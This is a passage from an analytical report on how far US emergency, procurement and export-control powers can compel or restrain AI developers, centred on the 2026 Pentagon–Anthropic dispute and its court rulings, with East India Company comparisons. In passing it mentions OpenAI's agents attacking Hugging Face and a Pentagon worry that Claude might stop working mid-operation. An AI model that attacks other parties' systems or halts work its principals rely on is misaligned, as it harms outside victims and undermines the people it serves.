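First, officials would have to find that the Army's programme is necessary or appropriate for national defence. The president has delegated this power, so he does not have to make the finding himself. The Commerce Department runs the priorities system for most industrial goods and services, and has authorised the Defense Department to place orders under that system.

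The Army would then issue a rated order, which *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules defines as a contract, subcontract or purchase order in support of an approved programme. The order must include a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that it is for national defence. The rating is either DO, which most orders have, or DX, which is for the most urgent programmes and takes precedence.

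The cloud company would have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It normally has to accept the order if it already supplies the service, and it cannot charge the Army more than it charges comparable customers. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet.

After accepting, the company would reschedule other customers' work as far as necessary. If it needed extra network equipment, it would pass the priority rating to its suppliers, who would also have to put its order first. The Act protects the company if displaced customers sue it for breach of contract.

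The Army would pay for what it used. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the cost would be:

10,000 chips × 24 hours × 60 days × $3 = $43.2 million

If the company ran 50,000 such chips, the order would occupy a fifth of them for two months. Other customers would notice, but the company would still be paid for its chips, so it would have little reason to fight the order.

An order for access to a model would follow the same steps. When the developer's servers were busy, they would process the Army's requests before anyone else's. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers this use of the priorities power well established, including for software. But priority would not help if the developer's terms prohibited what the Army wanted to do with the model.

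### How presidents have used the Act

The government used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers. It has barely used that power since, but it places priority orders routinely. By a commonly cited estimate, the Defense Department places about 300,000 of them a year, mostly without argument.

Presidents have also used the Act for purposes unrelated to war. The news agency AP reports that the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations used it to keep gas and electricity flowing to California's utilities during an energy crisis. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, officials used it to prioritize orders for food, bottled water and electrical repairs. President Biden used it in 2022 to speed up baby formula production.

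During the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration gave vaccine contracts priority and paid manufacturers to expand. Trump also invoked the Act in March 2020 to require General Motors, a car company, to accept orders for ventilators. General Motors had already announced that it would help build ventilators, and it soon signed a contract worth about $489 million for 30,000 of them. We therefore can't tell from this case whether a court would have forced an unwilling company to make a new product.

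Recent presidents have relied heavily on Title III. Biden used it for munitions and clean energy, and Trump has used it for minerals and energy. Reuters reports in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* that on 22 October 2026 he declared petroleum production essential to national defence, which could allow the government to fund oil projects. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents now use the law as a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. These examples support his claim about Title III, but they are weaker evidence that presidents can use the Act to compel firms, because companies seldom object to subsidies.

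The Act's first major use on AI developers was a demand for information. In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 used Title VII to require companies that trained the most powerful models to tell the government about their training, their safety test results and how they protected their model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Until officials set a different threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

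The duty lasted less than fifteen months. Even if it had still applied in 2026, it might not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, since it covered training and test results rather than incidents. A president could bring back a similar duty by executive order while Title VII remains in force. Republicans called the original an overreach, so a restored version would probably face criticism and perhaps a lawsuit. Still, requiring a firm to report demands much less of it than requiring it to change its product.

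### Can the Act make a firm change its model?

The Pentagon raised this question in February 2026 when it threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates two demands the government might make. It could demand the existing model without the contract terms that restrict how customers use it, or it could demand that the developer retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks.

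The government's best argument on the contract terms is that it is asking for the same product, with the same weights and capabilities. Only the conditions of sale would change, and the allocation power expressly covers conditions. The developer can reply that its restrictions are part of the service, that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone, and that the Act does not clearly let the government order a product that does not exist.

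The Commerce Department's rules let a developer reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. But Commerce can override both exceptions, and it belongs to the same administration that would be making the demand. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks neither side has an easy case. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

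The developer has a better case against forced retraining. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, point out that developers build many safeguards into a model through training. Removing them would produce a different system, which might behave unpredictably when the military used it to choose targets or conduct surveillance. They also note that Anthropic had already made Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions for national security work. The government could cite Claude Gov as proof that such changes are part of Anthropic's normal business. But Anthropic chose which restrictions to relax, so the example does not establish that the government could make that choice for the company.

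The Act gives the government some support, because its definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, which could describe retraining a model. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have also taken the view that they can require companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, answers that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that.

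Courts might agree with Baker because of the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authority from Congress before the executive uses an old or vague law for something very important. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court had recently relied on the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine fits this case imperfectly, since Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents give firms orders. But an order to serve the Army first is much closer to what Congress had in mind than an order to change how a model makes decisions.

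An order to retrain a model might also violate the First Amendment if choices about training are expression, because it would compel the developer to express values it rejects. No court has settled this. In 2024 the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends.

In the closest earlier dispute, in 2015 and 2016, the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and one federal magistrate judge in New York refused. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that helps courts carry out their orders, so the government would have a stronger starting point under the DPA. Still, the refusal suggests that judges may hesitate to make a company build something that defeats its own product.

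Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer quoted by AP, says that no government has ever used the DPA to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe. Bullock expects that a developer given such an order would obey under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it, which a court can sometimes do within days. On the arguments so far, the government looks likely to lose a case over forced retraining, while a case over new contract terms looks close.

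Presidents can sometimes get what they want without going to court, because a company executive who is unsure of the law may give in to a threat. Congress can limit this somewhat by refusing to renew the Act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's warning that using the law to "extort American companies" would destroy the bipartisan agreement that sustains it. A House committee also voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit might not achieve much, because presidents have often declared national emergencies over matters that most people would not consider emergencies.

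### The steel seizure of 1952

On 2 June 1952, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize steel mills without a statute authorizing it. That April, during the Korean War, steelworkers had been about to strike. Truman said a stoppage would endanger the troops and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills, and the companies sued.

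Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the court said that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that it came from neither. The DPA still included a requisition power at the time, but the government had not followed that procedure, which it considered too slow and cumbersome. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a power of seizure in labour disputes.

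Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later cases. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

Under Jackson's test, a president has strong authority to issue an ordinary priority order to an AI developer. A president who ordered a developer to retrain a model would have to persuade a court that the DPA covers the order. A president who sent officials to take over a developer's offices and data centres would probably be in Truman's position, because Congress let the DPA's requisition power expire and has not passed a similar law for AI. Congress could pass such a law, but the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation for the property.

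Truman had to give the steel mills back after a court ruled against him, and the steelworkers then went on strike for about seven weeks. Charles I kept the money from the Company's pepper, although he led a far less capable state.

### Export controls rest on another law

Export controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is permanent, so they would continue if the DPA expired. After an earlier export law lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls going under emergency economic powers until Congress passed the 2018 Act. The Act lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system and decides who needs a licence.

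If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer, even in its own office, US export law treats the release as an export to the engineer's country, known as a deemed export. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, so a control on a model's technology could affect a developer's own staff as well as its customers.

The bureau can write general rules, or it can send a single company a letter requiring a licence for a particular product. The letter can take effect immediately, without the public notice that normally comes before a new rule. Officials used such a letter in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's Fable model also rested on export controls.

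The 2018 Act's penalties are much heavier than the DPA's. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and the government can bar a company from exporting. The Act also exempts decisions made under it from the general law that firms use to challenge regulators in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it has fewer ways to challenge the order.

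It is less clear what counts as exporting an AI model. Sending the weights abroad is a transfer of software or technology. A rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. A foreign customer who types a question into a model running in Virginia receives an answer but not the weights. In past guidance, the bureau generally did not treat using software on a remote computer as an export of that software. A developer could therefore contest an order that stopped foreigners from using its model, although the government might reply that the answers contain controlled technology.

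Export controls also do not directly restrict an American citizen who uses an American model in the United States. But a developer that cannot tell which customers are foreign nationals may have to withdraw the model from everyone.

### Forbidding is easiest, and compelling new work is hardest

The government can more easily forbid a developer to supply a model than compel it to do something. Export law is permanent, the penalties are serious, and officials do not need the developer's expertise. They can check compliance by trying to use the model. A ban cannot recover weights that someone has already copied, and it may reach domestic users only by accident. But a firm with offices and data centres in the United States would struggle to ignore one.

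The government can take priority over other customers nearly as easily when it wants something the developer already sells. Agencies have decades of practice at this, and the developer receives its usual price. But the government depends on Congress to keep renewing the DPA, and it has to accept the product more or less as it is.

Forcing people to do new work is much harder, and better legal authority would solve only part of the problem. A court can order a developer to retrain a model, but the people who know how to do it could resign. Those who stayed could follow the order and produce a poor model, and officials might not be able to tell whether the failure was deliberate. Similarly, Charles I could take pepper that was already in London, but he could not have made unwilling merchants organise a successful voyage to fetch more.

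Emergency powers are therefore better suited to a developer that supplies something dangerous than to one that refuses to supply something the state needs. The government can stop a model today and can probably get priority access to an existing one, but it has no reliable way to make an unwilling developer keep producing better models.

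## What happened when the US government used its powers on Anthropic in 2026?

The US government confronted Anthropic twice in the first half of 2026. In February the Pentagon demanded that the company drop two restrictions on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon shut it out of defence work but did not get the contract it wanted. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours the company had switched them off for everyone.

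### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

The US government and Anthropic had worked together before they fell out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, records that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two uses they prohibited were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

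In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may do within the law. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, added that the company's leaders had suggested officials could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. He also worried that Claude might stop working when soldiers needed it. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation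 as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also said that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law was not enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the restrictions.

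The Pentagon argues about who should decide, while Anthropic argues largely about what Claude can safely do and what the law fails to cover, so neither side fully answers the other. The restrictions were also less of an immediate obstacle than the dispute suggests. They were contract terms, and once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see what users asked it, change it or shut it down. The company could influence only the next version, through training.

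### The February ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers and that none of them would have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

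Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile. The first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to keep, and the second implied that the military needed it too much to lose it.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

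Most civilian agencies moved quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

### The designation and the 180-day removal order

A supply-chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, he sent two letters. One relied on section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces, which protects the Pentagon's national security systems. The other relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which applies across federal procurement.

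The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memorandum that gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' defence work. Lin's order dates the memorandum to 5 March and Bot Mutiny gives 6 March; either date puts the deadline at the beginning of September.

The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models after it had called the company a danger. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the models supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Michael also kept negotiating, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth's determination, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." Two days before the email, he had written in a memorandum that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the designation looks at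 least partly like a way to improve the Pentagon's bargaining position.

The measures also worried Anthropic's customers. More than a hundred businesses asked the company how they would be affected, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by half or more and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

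### Two courts reach different results

Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It had to bring two cases, because Congress requires challenges under FASCSA to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The company challenged everything else before Lin in California.

Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. From then on, the government could keep Claude out of defence work but could not enforce the wider ban.

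The final rulings followed the same pattern. On 27 August Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and ruled against the wider measures. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
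| Does the risk require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. Lin held that section 3252 covers hidden attacks by enemies, and that a supplier does not become an enemy by openly insisting on contract terms. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, did not dispute her reading of that statute. But he held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" it under FASCSA, regardless of Anthropic's intentions.

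The majority was also more willing than Lin to accept the Pentagon's account of the danger. The government at first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but it later dropped the claim that the company could manipulate a model already in use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Lin treated this change as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic would train future versions, because the Pentagon could not rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber".

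The judges disagreed about procedure too. Both statutes require the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures. Lin found no sign that it had, beyond standard phrases saying none were available. She also noted that Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but that this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every contractor's use of Claude. It excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic later had a chance to object and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

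The courts disagreed about the government's motive, which the difference in statutes cannot explain. Lin relied on Michael's memorandum, which said Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety, and had excluded the company only when it refused the contract term. Both motives were probably present, since Michael's memorandum mentions the contract terms as well as the press statements. The legal question is whether Hegseth would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, which is unclear from the record.

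Lin's ruling limited how far the government could punish Anthropic, but it left the Pentagon free to stop buying from the company. She said nobody disputed the department's right to choose its own AI supplier. The government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In Mann's terms, the ruling restrained despotic power, because a minister could not use a social media post to order thousands of private companies to boycott another.

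### Judge Henderson's dissent and the appeals

Judge Karen Henderson disagreed with her two D.C. Circuit colleagues about what "manipulate" means in FASCSA. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as meaning only similarly subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

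Many suppliers could fit the majority's definition. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer who does not pay, and could therefore "deny" the government its product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling treats open licensing terms as a security threat. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in a narrow reading. The government must also show a real danger to national security and a lack of milder options, which could limit the ruling's reach, but the majority deferred heavily to the Pentagon on both.

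On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It complained that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into "one that presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a prediction on.

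The California case may also continue. The government said in August that it would appeal, as The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reported. The government had already appealed Lin's temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The exclusion remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active legal requirement. Some contractors may drop Claude altogether, because it can be hard to tell whether an accounting tool that runs on Claude, for example, contributes to a defence contract. The exclusion could therefore reduce Anthropic's sales well beyond the work it legally covers.

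### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's second action against Anthropic in 2026 was an export control, unrelated to the purchase of Claude. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a directive restricting who could receive Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the deemed-export rule, the restriction applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as customers abroad.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. An online service may know a customer's payment card and rough location, but neither proves citizenship. Business customers make the problem harder, since a firm may give access to hundreds of employees of many nationalities. Anthropic would have had to check all of these people before it could safely let any back in. Given the penalties for breaking export law, withdrawing the models from everyone was the safest way to comply at short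 notice.

Anthropic complied within hours, whereas Parliament had needed about two years just to cap the East India Company's dividends. Anthropic might have contested whether letting foreigners use a model counts as exporting it, but it switched the models off.

The government already knew something about Anthropic's Mythos models. In April the company had briefed senior officials on an earlier one before giving anyone outside access to it, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use it. The dispute over the Pentagon contract had evidently not ended cooperation between the government and Anthropic on cybersecurity. But the government's knowledge came largely from Anthropic, so the June order is better evidence that the government can act than that it can discover a danger on its own.

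The suspension was temporary, and how far it disciplined Anthropic beyond the interruption depends on the terms of the models' return. If Anthropic had to change its safeguards or its checks on customers, the government changed the product as well as stopping it. If officials simply lifted the restriction, they showed only that they could impose a pause. We can't tell from this episode whether the government could have kept the models offline for a year, when its own agencies and many American businesses might have been pressing for their return.

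### What stopping, excluding and compelling achieved

| Aim | Means | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a product | Export-control directive | Hours | Anthropic withdrew both models, and access later returned |
| Exclude a supplier | Supply-chain risk designation | A week from the ultimatum to the determination, then up to 180 days for removal | Anthropic lost its defence work |
| Compel new terms | Ultimatum and threat to use the Defense Production Act | Three-day deadline | Anthropic refused, and the government did not use the Act |

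Excluding Anthropic took longer than stopping a product, which required only one firm to obey an order. To exclude the company, the government had to change its own behaviour, and the armed forces had built Claude into their work. Hegseth also threatened to compel Anthropic to keep working for the government while the two were in dispute. The government never issued that order, so the dispute does not show whether Anthropic would have obeyed it or a court would have allowed it.

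The D.C. Circuit's reasoning shows why the Pentagon preferred excluding Anthropic to keeping it as an unwilling supplier. The department needed new versions of its AI systems and did not trust Anthropic to train them. Taking the existing model by force would not have solved that problem.

Exclusion is also a weak form of discipline. The order disciplined contractors, who had to stop using Claude for defence work, but Anthropic lost a customer and kept its terms. The day after the company's stock market debut in November, Michael was still complaining on CNBC that Anthropic would not let the military use its software for weapons development or battlefield management. His list was longer than the two restrictions in the court record, but he clearly did not think he had won the argument over terms.

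### Why Anthropic's revenue does not settle the argument

Anthropic did very well during the dispute. Reuters' source put its annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any firm had raised in a listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The article gives conflicting figures for the company's total value, all above $1 trillion. The shares sold at $83 and ended their first day at $97.17.

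The two courts drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's success. The D.C. Circuit noted a reported valuation of more than $900 billion and doubted that the exclusion had done the company's reputation much extra harm. Lin had rejected a similar argument a month earlier, because her own order had suspended the wider measures since March. Investors were valuing a company that had lost its defence work but could still sell to everyone else, so the valuation is little evidence of what Hegseth's full boycott would have done.

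Anthropic's total revenue is also too large and changes too fast to show the effect of losing defence work. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of $65 billion in revenue. Losing $5 billion of business from defence contractors would be serious, at nearly 8% of revenue, but strong demand elsewhere could still hide it. The June suspension fell in the same period and may also have reduced sales. Publicity from the dispute could have attracted some customers and driven others away. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it is suing, so it has a reason to give a high estimate.

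A better test would use only Anthropic's sales to defence contractors. If those sales fell after March while the same contractors bought more from OpenAI or Google, the exclusion would be the likely cause. Sales to similar firms with no defence work would show what might have happened without the exclusion.

The share price is no better as evidence. Anthropic's shares fell to about $87 before trading opened on the morning of Michael's CNBC interview, and Freedom Bunker reports that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained about the timing of Michael's remarks. But the shares had already dropped from a first-day high of $115.10, so we cannot tell whether the remarks affected the price.

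### A dominant state, or a firm that refused and prospered?

On one reading of 2026, the state is clearly in charge. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, and it responded to the exclusion by hiring lawyers. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Michael wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments. The government did all this without using the Defense Production Act or seizing anything.

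The opposite reading is that a company refused the world's most powerful military and became far more valuable. In August, Open Magazine's *The Claude War* said that Anthropic had taken on the Pentagon "and Won". That was premature, since the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company four weeks later. But the claim still partly holds, because Anthropic kept its two restrictions and its right to sell to the rest of the economy.

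Both readings are partly right, because they are about different powers. The first is about whether Anthropic must obey a lawful order, and the second is about whether it must sell on terms it dislikes. A firm that turns down a contract has not defied the state. By this report's standard, Anthropic did not escape state control in 2026, since it obeyed the measures in force while it challenged them in court. It filed a petition for rehearing, whereas in the Cossijurah case the East India Company's soldiers drove off a royal court's sheriff.

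Three kinds of evidence would help decide which reading better describes the balance of power. The first is whether the Pentagon can manage without Claude. If other models serve it equally well, excluding Anthropic did the state little harm, and it could do so again. If the department returns to Anthropic on the company's terms, Anthropic's refusal will have worked. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, which left room for other uses.

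How other developers respond is just as important. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and Henderson expected the next supplier to feel the pressure. If OpenAI, Google and others drop restrictions they would otherwise have kept, the government will have disciplined much of the industry even though Anthropic never gave in. This effect would be hard to prove, because a company that changes its terms to avoid trouble has little reason to say so.

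Evidence of how Anthropic would respond to an order that threatened its survival is the hardest to get. The June suspension was short, and the loss of defence work left most of its business intact, so Anthropic could obey both times without serious harm to its business. An order to keep its best models offline for a year would be a much harder test of the company's willingness to comply and the government's willingness to enforce the order.

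## Why might a state that can discipline a firm hold back?

In June 2026 the US government took two leading AI models offline within hours. It has not used its powers to slow AI development in general, and President Trump has said it won't. A state's choice not to use a power it has is called forbearance.

From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a state is choosing to hold back or lacks the power or knowledge to act. Parliament did nothing in the late 1760s about how the East India Company governed Bengal, but many members barely knew what was happening there. Bowen (2009) reports in *The policy-makers* that only nineteen of the members elected in 1768 had ever been to India, and seven of those were Company directors. Before 1772 few members thought making policy for India was their business. Plenty had been printed on the subject, but members mostly didn't read it. After the committees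 of 1772 and 1773 reported, Parliament still left the Company in charge, and that restraint is easier to call a choice.

A government that knows about a problem and could act may still hold back because it depends on the firm, because the firm influences its decisions, or because ministers believe that restraining the firm would do the country too much harm.

### Dependence and rivalry between states

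A firm with what Susan Strange called structural power shapes the choices a government has, so it doesn't need to win an argument with the government. Strange located this power in security, production, finance and knowledge. Marcuzzi and Terzi find SpaceX strong in all four.

They also explain why a government might let such power grow. A state racing a rival wants its best firm to advance as fast as possible, and any rule that slows the firm could help the rival. So the state supports its national champion and comes to rely on it more, until it faces a company "whose cooperation it can court but not command".

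This account fits the Company best in wartime. From the 1740s its soldiers and the king's navy fought the French for influence in southern India, and its ships brought home much of the saltpetre that Britain needed for gunpowder. Parliament easily renewed the Company's charter in 1793, just after another war with France had begun.

Rivalry explains other dates less well. British forces captured Pondicherry, the main French base in India, in 1761, so France was a weak competitor there in the years when Parliament did least about Bengal. In 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India even though Britain was still fighting Napoleon, partly because the war had left other merchants wanting access to the Indian market.

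Financial dependence probably mattered more in 1773. The Company's payments to the Treasury were modest, but its shares and bonds had spread through British finance. Marcuzzi and Terzi quote the politician Thomas Pownall, who equated the Company's collapse with "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire". Parliament not only held back but also helped the Company sell its unsold tea. The Tea Act of 1773 let it ship tea directly to America, where it could undercut local merchants. The act led to the Boston Tea Party and made Britain's quarrel with the colonists much worse. Dalrymple overstates its effect when he says, in the essay that DT Next republished, that it cost Britain thirteen colonies, since the colonists had been resisting British taxes since the 1760s.

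The American armed forces now depend on AI developers to some degree. According to Dalrymple, the Pentagon has given OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Agencies that defend government networks have also used Anthropic's models to look for weaknesses. Yet the Pentagon gave itself only 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Having three other suppliers must have made that decision easier, and the Pentagon could not have treated SpaceX the same way.

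SpaceX also has more immediate power over military operations. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to enable Starlink coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, reportedly thwarting a Ukrainian naval drone attack. Anthropic could not have done this to the Pentagon, because it had no access to models already running on military systems. A developer has power over an army mainly because the army needs its next model, so officials have some time to find another supplier.

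Developers have more structural power over knowledge. Governments learned about several of the 2026 incidents from the firms responsible, and under the White House Accord, the companies work out their own standards. A firm that helps decide which models count as dangerous has less need to resist the rules later.

The economy may depend on AI more than the armed forces do. In 2025 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US gross domestic product but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. That category includes much that is unrelated to AI, and the United States imports a lot of the equipment, which reduces the net contribution. Furman also thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries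 would have grown faster, perhaps making up about half the difference. His figure is also over a year old, but even if we discount it heavily, a president who expects to be judged on growth has a strong reason not to frighten investors in AI.

No single developer controls that investment, however. Much of it comes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which build data centres for many customers. Making one developer delay a model might barely affect construction, but a rule that convinced investors the whole industry would earn less could affect it a great deal. The state's dependence on this investment therefore protects the industry from general rules much better than it protects Anthropic or OpenAI from an order addressed to one company alone.

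Developers might also threaten to leave. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, list relocation among the ways AI firms can deter regulation, and give Singapore, where technology provided 17.7% of output in 2024, as an example of a country exposed to decisions made elsewhere. The threat is much less credible against the United States, which controls exports of advanced chips and AI technology. Singh and Reuel also point out that states often strengthen AI firms deliberately, through subsidies, lenient rules or protection from antitrust cases, because they expect to gain from the firms' success. A state that seems to hold back out of fear of a powerful firm may therefore sometimes be pursuing industrial policy.

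Some members of Congress are already worried about a repeat of the 1773 bailout. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that on 29 October progressives in the House of Representatives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses. Nobody had proposed such a bailout. A resolution would do little to bind a later Congress facing a financial crisis.

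### Company men in Parliament

The number of members of Parliament with a stake in the Company depends on what counts as a stake. The most careful count for the later period is in Philips's *The East India Company 1784-1834* (1940). It includes directors, shipowners and others who did business with the Company in London, as well as men who had served in India and some of their relatives.

| Date | East India members | Share of the House of Commons |
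|---|---|---|
| July 1784 | 60 | 11% |
| August 1802 | 95 | 14% |
| October 1806 | 103 | 16% |
| 1830 | 62 | 9% |
| 1834 | 45 | 7% |

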